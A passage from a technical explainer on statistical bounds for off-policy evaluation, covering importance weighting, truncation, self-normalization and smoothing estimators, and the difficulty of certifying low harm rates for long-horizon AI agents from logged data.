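Thomas suggested that Anderson's bound might beat the truncated bound if it used a better statistic. Learned-Miller and Thomas proposed such a bound in *A New Confidence Interval for the Mean of a Bounded Random Variable* (2019). They proved that it is always tighter than Hoeffding's and never looser than Anderson's, but only conjectured that it is valid in general.

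*A triply efficient finite-sample confidence interval for bounded means* (2026) shows that the bound is equivalent to one based on a test by Norbert Gaffke, and that a 2026 theorem of Vlassis and Thomas settles the conjecture. *Exact, narrow and fast* (2026) describes the test for non-negative data. The analyst appends a zero to the n observations and averages all n + 1 values with random weights. The weights can be the lengths of the n + 1 pieces made by cutting a line of length 1 at n random points. After many repetitions, the 5th percentile of these averages is a 95% lower bound on the mean.

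This method needs no range or threshold, and the observations can come from different distributions with the same mean. For the mountain-car data, the variance limit of 60 implies a lower bound of about 0.15 or higher, roughly what truncation achieved. So there is now a fairly simple way to get a lower bound from weighted data with a very long upper tail, which was the hard part of the original problem.

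### Choosing advertisements

For their second experiment, which was closer to a business decision, Thomas and colleagues trained a simulator on data from the website of a Fortune 50 company with hundreds of thousands of visitors a day. The simulator describes each user with 31 numbers. At each of 20 steps, a policy shows an advertisement from one of two groups and receives a reward of 1 if the user clicks. Users click at only about 0.4% of steps, so most trajectories contain no clicks.

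The existing policy earned an average of 0.0765 clicks per trajectory, and a new policy from a learning algorithm earned about 0.086, or 12% more. Thomas and colleagues found these averages by running each policy a million times in the simulator, which a company could not do before a real release. They wanted to know how much of the improvement they could have established from the old policy's data alone.

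| Data | 95% lower bound on clicks per trajectory | Guaranteed improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 2 million trajectories from the old policy | 0.077 | 0.7% |
| 5 million from the old policy | 0.0803 | 5% |
| The same 5 million and 1 million from the new policy | 0.081 | 6% |

The paper prints the last bound as 0.81, but this is evidently a misprint, because the true average is 0.086. With up to 20 million trajectories, Hoeffding's bound never rose above −22.

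Two million trajectories were enough to justify a trial, but the guaranteed gain was so small that Thomas and colleagues thought it might not cover the cost of switching. The staged release they simulated, with more old data first and then a limited deployment, is a sensible way to use such bounds. However, each of the three bounds has a 5% chance of failing, so the chance that at least one fails could be as high as 15%. The guarantees are for the simulator, and they carry over to the real website only if its users behave the same way.

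Thomas later repeated the exercise with data from another company and at most 10 visits per user. In that simulator, 100,000 trajectories were enough to show that a new policy would raise the click rate from 0.432% to at least 0.447%. The shorter trajectories probably helped because they keep the weights smaller. A tenth of the data also came from a policy that chose between the two groups with equal probability, which limits the weight to at most 2 per step.

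### From a high click rate to a low harm rate

The advertiser needs only a lower bound on the new policy's performance to decide whether to adopt it. If the bound is too low, the company keeps its old policy and loses some clicks. A safety claim, however, needs an upper bound on harm, which truncation makes invalid.

Suppose the mountain-car returns had measured harm. An upper bound on the average after truncation at 100 would be somewhat above 0.19. But a trajectory with a weighted harm of 500,000 and a probability of one in a million would add 0.5 to the true average, and about 90% of samples of 100,000 trajectories would not contain it. Such a trajectory is consistent with the known facts, because the weights can reach 1.5 billion and the total average would still be below 1.

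When harm has a known maximum, the solution is to count safety, as with the server agent in the first section. Let H be the harm in a trajectory, between 0 and 1, and let w be its weight. Then

average of wH = 1 − average of w(1 − H).

The quantity w(1 − H) is never negative and has a long upper tail, which truncation can handle. If L is a 95% lower bound on its average, 1 − L is a 95% upper bound on harm. Chandak and colleagues subtract the largest possible outcome to switch the tails, but the subtraction also works with any other constant. Subtracting the smallest possible outcome keeps the long tail at the top, so truncation gives a valid lower bound. A two-sided interval therefore needs two separate calculations.

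The subtraction has to come before the weighting, as Thomas also points out. For the server agent that acts alone in 1 decision in 1,000, the weighted harm is usually 0 and at most 600. If we subtract this from 600, almost all the values equal 600, and truncating them at 300 would halve the average. The threshold would have to stay near 600, and with 1,000 records the range term would be about 5, which is useless for bounding a rate that can't exceed 1. If we subtract first, nearly all the weighted safe outcomes are about 0.4 and only the rare solo decisions reach 600, so a low threshold lowers the average by no more than those few decisions contribute to it.

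Counting safe outcomes also keeps the bound valid when the behavior policy never takes some action that the target policy would take. The log contains no information about that action, so weighting the harm directly would leave out any harm it causes and give an estimate that is too low. Weighting the safe outcomes leaves out any safe results instead, which in effect treats the action as always harmful and makes the bound on harm too high.

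*Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* sets the large weights to zero and then averages all the weights. If the average is W, a share 1 − W of the new policy's behavior lies in areas that the log barely covers. The upper bound assumes the maximum harm for that whole share, then adds the harm estimated from the rest and a margin for sampling error. For the server agent, discarding the weight of 600 leaves W at about 0.4, so about 60 percentage points of the earlier 62% upper bound come from decisions the log barely covers, and only about 2 come from observed harm and sampling error.

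The developer can also use the split to decide what to do next. The developer needs a longer log of the same kind if the sampling margin dominates, but should collect data differently if the unexplored share does, for instance by letting the current agent act alone more often under supervision.

These methods all require the true probabilities with which the old policy chose its actions. Chandak and colleagues warn that estimated probabilities can bias the results, and say their methods cannot be used where hard guarantees are needed and nobody recorded the true probabilities.

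An average can also hide rare disasters. In *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation*, Chandak, Niekum and colleagues extend the truncated bound from the mean to the whole distribution of returns. They bound the probability of a return at or below each of several chosen values, splitting the 5% error allowance among them. The resulting band gives bounds on other quantities, such as the average return in the worst 1% of cases. But if the upper bound on the probability of a very bad return is above 1%, the band allows every return in the worst 1% to be the lowest possible, so the lower bound on their average is just the lowest possible return, which was already known.

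### Certifying one harm in a million

Counting safety works well for showing that harm is below, say, 10%, but it is much harder to show that harm is very rare. Suppose a developer wants to show that at most one trajectory in a million is harmful. The lower bound on the safe rate then has to reach 0.999999. Values truncated at c cannot average more than c, so c has to be practically 1 or more. The range term is then at least 8.6/n, and getting it down to one in a million takes more than 8.6 million trajectories, all of them safe.

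That calculation assumes perfect overlap, where the new policy is identical to the old one and every weight is therefore 1. About 3 million direct tests without a failure would support the same claim, so the empirical Bernstein formula requires nearly 3 times as many samples as needed. Gaffke's method removes this excess. With n ones and an added zero, the random weight on the zero exceeds 3/n in about 5% of draws, so the upper bound on harm is about 3/n.

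Once the policies differ, the spread of the weights matters much more than the range term. Suppose the old policy picks each of two actions half the time and the new one picks the first 75% of the time. The weights are 1.5 and 0.5, so the policies overlap very well by ordinary standards. But even if no decision causes harm, the average weight in a sample will differ slightly from 1. The bound must include a margin for this difference, as though it might be harm, and that margin shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n.

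Weighting the harm directly avoids this problem, because a harmless decision contributes 0 whatever its weight. The analyst can then apply the empirical Bernstein bound without truncation if the log covers every action of the new policy and the largest weight is known. The table compares the two methods for a log with no harmful decisions and a target of one in a million at 95% confidence.

| Change from old policy to new | Largest weight | Decisions needed, weighting safe outcomes | Decisions needed, weighting harm |
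|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 8.6 million | 8.6 million |
| One of two actions goes from 50% to 75% | 1.5 | 1.8 trillion | 13 million |
| Solo decisions go from 0.1% to 60% | 600 | 2.6 quadrillion | 5.2 billion |

Gaffke's method would cut all of these to a little over a third.

Counting safe outcomes is better for getting a usable bound from a small log, while weighting the harm is better for getting a very low bound from a large one. For the server agent, whose true harm rate is 6.4%, a typical log of 1,000 decisions gives an upper bound of about 62% from the safe outcomes, but weighting the harm gives a vacuous bound above 5. With 100,000 decisions, the safe outcomes give about 27% and the weighted harm about 17%.

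Neither method is practical for certifying a harm rate of one in a million when the weights are extreme. For the two mountain-car policies, whose largest weight is about 1.5 billion after only 20 steps, certifying that rate by weighting the harm would take about 13 quadrillion trajectories.

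## Long tasks: how importance weights grow with the number of steps

The mountain-car weights could become so large because a trajectory's weight is the product of one ratio per step. In a single task, an AI agent built on a language model may take hundreds of actions and write thousands of tokens, the word fragments that a model generates one at a time. Over that many steps, even two very similar policies produce weights so large that no realistic amount of logged data is enough for a useful guarantee, unless the analyst can assume something about how the task works.

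### Why almost all weights end up near zero

Suppose the behavior policy picks each of two actions half the time, and the target policy picks the first one 65.8% of the time. The ratio of target to behavior probability is then 1.316 for the first action and 0.684 for the second, and the squared ratio averages 1.1. The importance weight is the product of the ratios at each step. If the steps are independent, the average squared weight is the product of the per-step averages, which is 1.1^T after T steps, or about 13,800 after 100 steps and 2.5 × 10^41 after 1,000. Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) give this formula for any two processes with independent steps in their survey, *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support*.

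The weight still averages 1, so a few huge weights must balance many tiny ones. In a typical logged trajectory, the two actions occur about equally often. Their ratios multiply to 1.316 × 0.684 = 0.9, so the trajectory's weight is 0.9^(T/2), which is about 0.005 after 100 steps. The huge weights come from trajectories that resemble the target policy's own, with the first action chosen at least 66 times in 100. A policy that picks at random produces fewer than one such trajectory in 1,000, yet these trajectories contribute about half of the average weight.

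| Steps | Typical weight | Average squared weight | Log size for an accurate estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.59 | 2.6 | 2 |
| 100 | 0.005 | 13,800 | 150 |
| 200 | 0.00003 | 190 million | 22,000 |
| 1,000 | 10^−23 | 2.5 × 10^41 | 5 × 10^21 |

### How large the log has to be

The last column of the table comes from a theorem in *The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015). It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of the natural logarithm of the weight over trajectories drawn from the target policy:

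D = average of ln(w) under the target policy.

D is 0 if the policies are identical and grows as they become more different. Chatterjee and Diaconis proved that a sample size of about exp(D) is necessary and sufficient for an accurate estimate, provided that ln(w) is usually close to its average.

A trajectory with weight w is w times rarer in the log than under the target policy. The target policy's typical trajectories have weights around exp(D), so a log with far fewer than exp(D) trajectories probably contains none of them.

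When steps are independent, their divergences add up. In the example, D is about 0.05 per step, so it is about 10 for 200 steps and 50 for 1,000. The log must then contain about exp(10), or 22,000, trajectories for 200 steps and exp(50), or 5 × 10^21, for 1,000. A simulator that produced a million trajectories per second would take about 160 million years to generate the larger log. These figures are rough estimates. At 1,000 steps, ln(w) varies by about 10 in either direction, so the requirement could be 20,000 times smaller or larger.

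An estimate based on the average squared weight would overstate how much logged data is needed, because trajectories that the target policy almost never produces dominate that average. Using the divergence corrects this, but the amount of data required still grows exponentially with the number of steps.

If the log is much smaller than exp(D), nearly all the weights in it are close to 0. The weighted safe outcomes then also average close to 0, so a valid upper bound on the harm rate is close to 1. Dividing by the sum of the weights doesn't help, because Chatterjee and Diaconis found the same threshold for estimates of that kind. Their proof also implies that if harm occurs in exactly the trajectories that are typical of the new policy and missing from the log, the estimated harm rate is 0 while the true rate is close to 1.

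The standard error estimated from the sample variance may look small even when the actual error is large. Chatterjee and Diaconis found this in an example with 100 steps and a target probability of 70%. They recommend looking at the largest weight's share of the total instead, and calling the sample adequate if this share is, say, below 1% on average. They also show that this check fails when nearly every weight is 1/2 and one very rare outcome accounts for the rest of the weight. The server agent's log had the same problem when it contained no solo decisions.

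To estimate the rate of a rare harm to within a fixed percentage, the analyst must compute D from the target policy's harmful trajectories alone. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) turns this result into a simple necessary and sufficient condition.

### Weighting less than the whole trajectory

If the total harm is a sum of harms at individual steps, the analyst can weight each one by the product of the ratios up to that step only. These per-decision weights leave out the ratios for later actions, which does not bias the estimate because later actions cannot change a harm that has already happened and their ratios average 1. Thomas computed 500,000 weighted returns both ways in a gridworld, a simple simulated maze. With whole-trajectory weights, 71% of the returns fell in the lowest bar of the histogram, while with per-decision weights the tallest bar held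 only 11%.

This helps with early steps but not late ones. In the example with two actions, the squared weight averaged over all 100 steps falls from 13,800 to about 1,500, but a harm at the last step is still weighted by the full product. There is no gain if graders judge only the finished task.

A much larger gain is possible if the current state of the task contains everything that matters for its future. This is the Markov property. In chess, for example, the position (along with a few details such as castling rights) determines what can happen next, however the players reached it. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Breaking the Curse of Horizon*, use this property to weight states instead of histories. The weight of a step is

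(how often the target policy visits the state / how often the behavior policy does) × (the ratio for the action taken there).

Suppose an agent walks around a ring of positions. The behavior policy moves clockwise 60% of the time and the target policy 40% of the time. In the long run, both visit every position equally often, so the first factor is 1 and the weight never exceeds 1.5, but the weight of a whole trajectory could reach 10^176 after 1,000 steps.

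Analysts usually know the action ratios but not how often the target policy would visit each state. Liu and colleagues estimate this from the condition that, in the long run, a policy must arrive in a state as often as it is there. They look for state weights that make the reweighted log satisfy this condition, and train a second function to find violations. They tested the method on a simulated taxi with 2,000 states over 400 steps, on traffic lights over 400 steps, and on a pendulum over 1,000 steps. For the taxi, the estimates were almost as accurate as those from running the target policy. They also improved with longer trajectories, while those from ordinary weights got worse.

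Two theoretical results indicate how much the Markov property helps, though the benefit depends on the setting. Kallus and Uehara (2019), in *Double Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes*, calculate the lowest squared error that a well-behaved estimator can achieve in large samples. This error generally grows exponentially with the number of steps H without the Markov property, but only polynomially with it. For tasks with finitely many states and actions, Yin and Wang (2020), in *Asymptotically Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation for Tabular Reinforcement Learning*, achieve a squared error of order H²/n from n trajectories. Since the total reward can be as large as H, the error relative to this range does not have to grow with H.

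State-based weights have three weaknesses for safety claims. The behavior policy must visit every state that the target policy visits. The analyst has to estimate the weights, and an ordinary confidence bound doesn't cover the estimation error. Finally, Chen and colleagues point out that the long-run version of these weights applies only to long-run averages, so it can't give the probability that a process reaches a certain state within a limited time, such as the chance that an agent deletes a database during a task.

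An intermediate approach weights only the last few steps before each outcome. This is reasonable if the effects of earlier actions fade. *Off-Policy Evaluation in Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes under Sequential Ignorability* (2021) shows that this works even when part of the state is hidden. The error shrinks more slowly than usual as data accumulate, and the paper proves that no method can do better in general under the same assumptions. An agent that installs a faulty program early in a task and runs it at the end would violate these assumptions.

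### Using predictions of future harm

A value function predicts the total future reward or harm from a given state and action. Doubly robust estimators start from this prediction and use importance weights only to correct its errors. If the predictions are good, the weights multiply small errors, and the variance falls. The estimate is correct in the long run if either the weights or the predictions are correct, which explains the name.

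With known weights, such an estimate is unbiased even if the predictions are poor, so confidence bounds for weighted data still apply. But these bounds require a known range, and an analyst who doesn't trust the predictions has to allow for a large error multiplied by the largest weight. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) proves that, in tasks where every history is a separate state, even a perfect value function leaves the variance caused by random events in the environment, and that no unbiased estimator can remove this variance without further knowledge. Kallus and Uehara combine doubly robust estimation with state-based weights, which avoids the exponential growth but again requires the Markov property.

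Feng, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *Accountable Off-Policy Evaluation With Kernel Bellman Statistics*, do without importance weights. Their method relies on the Bellman equation, according to which the value of a state and action equals the immediate reward plus the (slightly discounted) value of what follows. It has three steps:

1. Choose a class of candidate value functions.
2. Keep all candidates that violate the Bellman equation on the logged data by no more than chance would explain.
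3. Report the highest and lowest average reward that any remaining candidate predicts.

If the true value function is in the class, it remains after the second step with high probability, and the highest prediction is then a valid upper bound. If we count harm as the reward, this gives the upper bound on harm that a safety claim needs. The method doesn't require the behavior policy's probabilities, and its margin doesn't grow exponentially with the number of steps. With a discount of 1% per step, values can't exceed 100 times the largest reward, however long the task.

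The upper bound on harm depends on the class of functions chosen in the first step. Feng and colleagues use smooth functions with a ceiling on their complexity, and the analyst has to choose that ceiling. As with the moment bounds for heavy-tailed losses, if the ceiling is too low, the upper bound on harm may be too low as well. A sudden, rare disaster is a sharp spike in the value function, which a low ceiling is likely to rule out. Discounting can also hide harm. With a discount of 1% per step, a disaster at step 500 counts for less than 1% of its actual size.

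### Tasks that defeat every method

The exponential growth can come from the task itself as well as from importance weights. *On Minimax Optimal Offline Policy Evaluation* (2014) gives the example of a "combination lock", a row of states in which one action moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the start. With 30 states, reaching the end takes 29 correct moves in a row. A behavior policy that picks actions at random does this in about 1 of 540 million attempts, while a target policy that always moves forward succeeds every time. If the last state is dangerous, a log of ordinary size will not show it. State-based weights do not help, even though the task has the Markov property, because the log almost never includes the last state.

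*Exponential Hardness of Off-Policy Evaluation under History-Dependent Logging* (Jajoo, 2026) proves that the problem can persist when the state is hidden, even if the log visits every state often. In the paper's example, an agent moves through one of two corridors that look identical. At each step it can continue in its corridor or take a gate into the upper or the lower one. At the end it receives a reward with probability 1/4 in one corridor and 3/4 in the other. The analyst knows everything except which corridor the agent enters if its first action is to continue.

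The target policy always continues, so its average reward is either 1/4 or 3/4. Once a logged trajectory passes through a gate, the first step no longer affects what follows, so the rest of the trajectory doesn't help determine which value is correct. Only trajectories that pass through no gate are informative, and their share shrinks by a third with each additional step. The behavior policy gives every action a probability of at least 1/6, and the agent is in each corridor at least a third of the time after the first step. Even so, the best possible method needs 43 trajectories for a 90% chance of identifying the correct value when there are 4 steps, and 143,982 when there are 24. For 100 steps, the same formula gives about 3 × 10^18.

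Jajoo also calculates that if the analyst can run the target policy, seven runs are enough for the same reliability, whatever the number of steps.

### Language model agents

A language model chooses each token based on all the text before it, so its state is the whole history. The state-based weight of a history is the product of all the ratios so far, which is the same as the trajectory weight. Two histories of a thousand tokens are also almost never the same. In their strict form, state-based weights therefore have no advantage over trajectory weights for language models.

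Chatterjee and Diaconis's theorem implies that importance weighting with a log of n tasks is reliable only if the two models' total divergence over a task is at most about ln(n), or 13.8 for a million tasks. That allows an average divergence of 0.014 per token if a task has 1,000 tokens, and 0.00014 if it has 100,000. Logging ten times as many tasks raises the limit by only 2.3.

If the exact wording makes no difference to the harm, computing the weight from actions instead of tokens leaves fewer ratios to multiply. The server agent from the first section then has one ratio per change to the servers. Its original two versions, which act alone in 10% and 60% of decisions, have a divergence of about 0.75 per decision. Evaluating tasks with 20 changes would require about 3 million logged tasks, and evaluating tasks with 40 changes would require about 10 trillion.

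Developers meet the same problem when they train a model on text that an earlier version wrote. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) notes that small shifts in token probabilities can make the weights heavy-tailed, so that a few samples dominate an update. According to *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026), practical systems replace the product with the ratios of single tokens, which is an approximation. *VESPO* (2026) describes another substitute, the geometric mean of the token ratios. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Training for Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Turn-Level Importance Sampling* (2025) computes this mean for each turn of an agent's task.

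These substitutes can make training more stable, but they can't support a safety bound. In the example with two actions and 1,000 steps, a typical trajectory of the old policy has a weight of about 10^−23, and a typical trajectory of the new one has a weight of about 10^22. The geometric means of their per-step ratios are 0.95 and 1.05. An evaluator who used these means as weights would report roughly the old policy's harm rate as the new one's.

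Recent evaluations of language models mostly avoid multiplying importance ratios over many steps. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) treats every turn of a conversation as a separate decision about which tool and style to use, so its horizon is a single turn. It caps the ratios at 50, which affects at most 0.29% of them, and does not claim to give an unbiased value for whole conversations.

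Lee et al. (2026), in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, used importance weights for whole trajectories to compare language models' treatment choices with the records of 500 patients. Even with each step's ratio capped at 20, the effective sample size was 2.1 for the basic model and 1.9 for the version with value-guided selection, where one patient accounted for two thirds of the total weight. The cap changed 89% of the basic model's ratios and 47% of the other version's, so most of the basic model's weights were no longer true importance weights. Lee et al. present these figures as context and also use a fitted value function, whose accuracy depends on different assumptions.

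Logs of AI agents may also come from a mixture of models, prompts and versions, which leaves the probabilities of the logged actions unknown. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) therefore trains a model of the environment on the logs and lets the new agent act in this simulation. This can cover many steps, but the main risk is that the simulation is wrong. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (2026) applies state-based weights to agents. It warns that collecting more logs from the old agent doesn't guarantee that the estimate ever becomes correct if the new agent reaches situations the old one never does. Chen and colleagues' list of open problems includes a theory of how errors grow with length in language models.

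Developers of language models can run the new system before releasing it, an option doctors often lack. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) can compute the weight of a whole response by feeding the logged text through the new model and reading off the probability of each token. But it points out that generating new text is cheap and expert grading is expensive, so it also offers a mode in which the new model writes fresh responses and a cheaper automated judge, calibrated against expert grades, scores them. This mode removes the product of ratios, but its accuracy depends on the calibration. An evaluator who still wants to use weights can choose the sampling model, as Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) do in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* by mixing two models token by token.

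## Choosing a policy from logged decisions: self-normalized and smoothed weights

When a system makes one decision at a time, each importance weight is a single ratio, not a product of many. The weights can still be very large, because the target policy may often take an action that the behavior policy almost never took. Researchers have developed several estimators that limit the influence of large weights, mostly to help companies pick the best of several candidate policies from a log. That task needs only lower bounds on reward. To get an upper bound on harm, an evaluator usually has to count safe outcomes as the reward, and the resulting bound can still be vacuous.

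In the standard setup, called a contextual bandit, the system observes a situation (the context), takes an action and receives a reward between 0 and 1. The log doesn't show what reward the other actions would have produced.

### Dividing by the sum of the weights

Ordinary importance weighting multiplies each reward R by its weight W, adds up the products and divides by the number of records n. Self-normalization divides by the sum of the weights instead:

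(W₁R₁ + … + WₙRₙ) / (W₁ + … + Wₙ).

Each reward is now weighted by its share of the total weight. The shares are never negative and add up to 1, so the estimate stays between 0 and 1 however large the weights are. The server agent, for example, acts alone once in 1,000 decisions. If a log of 1,000 decisions contains two harmful solo decisions, each with a weight of 600, the ordinary estimate of the new version's harm rate is about 1.2, which is impossible, while the self-normalized estimate is about 0.75.

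The ordinary estimate is correct on average, while the self-normalized one has a bias that disappears only as the number of logged decisions grows. The shared denominator also makes the terms of the sum depend on each other, so Hoeffding's inequality and similar results for independent observations don't apply directly.

Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues (2021), in *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting*, derived a lower bound that holds for logs of any size. If v is the target policy's true average reward and v̂ is the self-normalized estimate, then with probability at least 1 − 2e^(−x), for any x of at least 2,

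v ≥ B · (v̂ − ε) − √(x / (2n)).

For 95% confidence, x is about 3.7. If v̂ − ε or the whole right side is negative, zero takes its place.

The concentration term ε covers random variation in the estimate. The analyst calculates it from how much the estimate could change if a fresh draw from the behavior policy replaced one logged action. A record with a small share of the total weight can't change the estimate much, so ε depends on the squares of the shares.

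The factor B corrects for the bias. It is close to 1 if the weights still add up to about n without the largest one, and it falls if a few rare actions account for much of the total weight. Because B multiplies the estimate, the bias correction alone can't make the bound negative.

The last term is Hoeffding's margin for the contexts. It is needed because the calculations of ε and B treat the logged contexts as fixed, but these are only a sample of the contexts the system will meet.

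Like other bounds for weighted data, this one requires the behavior policy's exact action probabilities. With these, a computer can repeatedly draw new actions for the logged situations and average over the resulting weights. This step requires no rewards, and it accounts for large weights that the log could have contained but didn't.

The bound also requires "one-hot" rewards, where exactly one action in each situation earns 1 and all others earn 0. Kuzborskij and colleagues added this assumption after finding a mistake in their original proof. The proof used an inequality that applies only if the sum of weighted rewards rises with the weights, but changing the action changes the reward as well as the weight. It is still not known whether that step holds without the new assumption. The correction usually makes little difference. For an ideal policy and 5,000 synthetic records, B fell from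 0.988 to 0.958, but for one learned policy on the smallest real dataset, it fell from 0.82 to 0.56.

The one-hot assumption holds when the task is to pick the correct label for an image, but not for the server agent's decision, because asking for approval and acting alone are both usually safe.

### Choosing among three candidates

Kuzborskij and colleagues tested the bound on classification problems, where the action is a predicted label and the reward is 1 if the label is correct. The behavior policy was systematically wrong about two labels. The candidates were an ideal policy and two policies learned from the log, and each method chose the candidate with the highest bound or estimate. The table gives the average reward of the chosen policy on new synthetic data with five labels.

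| Basis for the choice | 5,000 records | 20,000 records |
|---|---|---|
| Self-normalized lower bound | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Lower bound with smoothed weights | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| Chebyshev lower bound | Always vacuous | Always vacuous |
| Doubly robust estimate, without a bound | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Empirical likelihood, an approximate bound | 0.84 | 0.88 |

The Chebyshev bound also uses the self-normalized estimate, but accounts for its variance more crudely. On eight real datasets of 1,484 to 28,056 records, the policies chosen by the new bound earned 0.90 or 0.91 on average, while those chosen by the doubly robust estimate earned between 0.21 and 0.91. The Chebyshev bound was vacuous on seven of the eight datasets. On two datasets every method's interval was vacuous at 99% confidence, so Kuzborskij and colleagues lowered the level to 95%.

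They also repeated one evaluation 100 times with 10,000 records and an effective sample size of 655. The new bound never exceeded the true value at any confidence level they tried, so it was more cautious than necessary. The empirical likelihood bound was much closer to the true value but exceeded it too often at high confidence levels.

These results concern a lower bound on reward. Kuzborskij and colleagues think their method should also give an upper bound, but they did not derive one. If exactly one action is safe in every situation, an evaluator can still get an upper bound by counting safe outcomes.

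The resulting upper bound on harm is weak even in the best case, when the two policies are identical and the log contains no harm. The corrections then add up to about 9.4/√n at 95% confidence. For 1,000 decisions that is 30%, while the zero-failure bound is 0.3%. To show that harm is below 1%, an evaluator would need about 880,000 decisions, compared with 300 for the zero-failure bound.

### What self-normalization hides

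Suppose an assistant that maintains a database can either delete records without a backup, which always causes harm, or archive them, which never does. The behavior policy deletes once in 10,000 decisions and the target policy deletes half the time, so the target policy's harm rate is 50%. The weight is 5,000 for a deletion and about 0.5 for archiving.

A log of 1,000 decisions contains no deletion with probability 0.9999^1,000, or about 90%, and the self-normalized estimate of harm is then exactly 0. Most of the other logs contain one deletion, which has a weight of 5,000 out of a total of about 5,500 and raises the estimate to 91%. The estimate averages about 9% over many logs, but no single log gives an estimate near 50%.

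The problem is visible in the weights, which should average about 1. In a log that contains no deletions, they average only 0.5 because half of the target policy's behavior is missing. With ordinary weighting, the safe outcomes also average 0.5, so the analyst can see that the log doesn't account for the other half. Self-normalization divides this 0.5 by the mean weight of 0.5, which gives a safe rate of 100%. Anyone who publishes a self-normalized estimate should therefore publish the mean weight with it.

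That check fails if the missing action is rarer. Suppose the target policy deletes once in 1,000 decisions, still ten times as often as the behavior policy. A deletion now has a weight of 10 and the safe action a weight of 0.9991. The log still has a 90% chance of containing no deletion, in which case the estimated harm is still 0 but the mean weight is 0.9991. The mean weight varies between logs of this length with a standard deviation of about 0.003, so a shortfall of 0.0009 can't be distinguished from ordinary variation. If the developer can tolerate one harmful decision in 10,000, this policy causes harm ten times too often.

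Kuzborskij and colleagues' bound remains valid for both target policies because its simulations include the deletions the log could have contained. When the target policy deletes half the time, those simulated deletions make ε larger than 1, and the upper bound on harm is 100%. When it deletes once in 1,000 decisions, the upper bound is about 30%.

### Adding a constant to the logging probability

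Several estimators shrink large weights gradually instead of cutting them off at a threshold. One of the simplest is implicit exploration, which Gabbianelli, Neu and Papini (2023), in *Importance-Weighted Offline Learning Done Right*, apply to logged decisions. If π is the target policy's probability for the logged action and μ is the behavior policy's, the estimate is the average of

R · π / (μ + γ),

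where γ is a small positive constant. No weight can then exceed 1/γ. Like truncation, this makes the estimate too low on average, which is safe for a lower bound. With probability at least 1 − δ,

v ≥ estimate − ln(1/δ) / (2γn).

This limits reward from below. It requires known logging probabilities and rewards between 0 and 1, but neither one-hot rewards nor a largest weight.

The bound in the other direction has an additional term, 2γC, where C is the average of reward divided by μ + γ under the target policy. C depends on the unknown rewards, but an evaluator who wants to bound harm directly can assume the worst, a harm of 1 for every action, and calculate C from the policies. But if the database assistant deletes half the time, the resulting upper bound for a log of 1,000 safe decisions is above 100% for every γ. Gabbianelli and colleagues conclude from this asymmetry that analysts with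 non-negative rewards should bound each direction separately instead of using two-sided inequalities.

For choosing a policy, the asymmetry is useful. Gabbianelli and colleagues prove that if one simply picks the candidate with the highest estimate, the loss compared with any other candidate is at most

(2C + 1) · √(ln(2N/δ) / n),

where N is the number of candidates, C belongs to the policy used for comparison, and γ equals the square root in the formula. Earlier results required the behavior policy to take every action with at least some minimum probability. In an experiment with a million records of letters of the alphabet, some logging probabilities were as low as 10^−100. Implicit exploration worked well for most values of γ, while an earlier method that subtracts a penalty for large weights was very sensitive to its settings.

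### Logarithmic smoothing

Sakhi, Aouali and colleagues (2024), in *Logarithmic Smoothing for Pessimistic Off-Policy Evaluation, Selection and Learning*, replace each weighted reward WR with

(1/λ) · ln(1 + λWR),

where λ is a positive constant. The logarithm leaves small values almost unchanged and lets large ones grow only slowly.

Their lower bound follows from Markov's inequality. The factors 1 + λWR are independent and each averages 1 + λv, so their product averages (1 + λv)^n. The product exceeds this average by a factor of 1/δ with probability at most δ. If G is the geometric mean of the factors, it follows that with probability at least 1 − δ,

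v ≥ (δ^(1/n) · G − 1) / λ.

The analyst has to choose λ in advance but doesn't need to know the range or the variance of the weighted rewards.

Sakhi and colleagues call this an upper bound on "risk", which could mislead a reader looking for a safety guarantee. They define risk as the negative of the average reward, with costs between −1 and 0, so the bound gives a lower limit on average reward. It does not give an upper limit on positive harm, for which their theorem adds a term that depends on the unknown distribution of the weighted outcomes.

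They prove that their bound is always at least as tight as the implicit exploration bound with γ = λ/2. In an experiment on a chess endgame dataset, they measure the gap between each bound and the true value as a share of that value.

| Bound | 256 records | 16,384 records |
|---|---|---|
| Self-normalized | 100% | 26% |
| Truncation with empirical Bernstein | 92% | 14% |
| Implicit exploration | 37% | 4.1% |
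| Logarithmic smoothing | 36% | 3.5% |

The rewards in this experiment were noisy and therefore not one-hot, so the corrected theorem of Kuzborskij and colleagues doesn't cover them. In 110 other tests, Sakhi and colleagues chose among four policies, including the behavior policy. Choosing by ordinary or self-normalized estimates sometimes led to a policy worse than the behavior policy, but choosing by lower bounds never did. Logarithmic smoothing found the best policy more often than the other bounds.

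All these bounds can give an upper bound on harm if safe outcomes count as the reward. The next table shows the results for the database assistant, using a log of 1,000 safe decisions and 95% confidence.

| Method | Upper bound if the target deletes half the time (true harm 50%) | Upper bound if it deletes once in 1,000 decisions (true harm 0.1%) |
|---|---|---|
| Self-normalized bound | 100% | 30% |
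| Implicit exploration, γ = 0.016 | 60% | 11% |
| Logarithmic smoothing, λ = 0.032 | 60% | 10% |
| Logarithmic smoothing, λ = 10 | 50.2% | 0.42% |
| Truncation with empirical Bernstein | 50.4% | 0.95% |

In their evaluation experiments, Sakhi and colleagues set λ to 1/√n, which is 0.032 for this log. A value of 10 works much better here because all the log's weights are equal. If half the weights were 0.5 and half were 1.5, the upper bound for a log without harm would be 12% with λ = 10 and 4.4% with λ = 0.1.

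### The log-sum-exponential estimator

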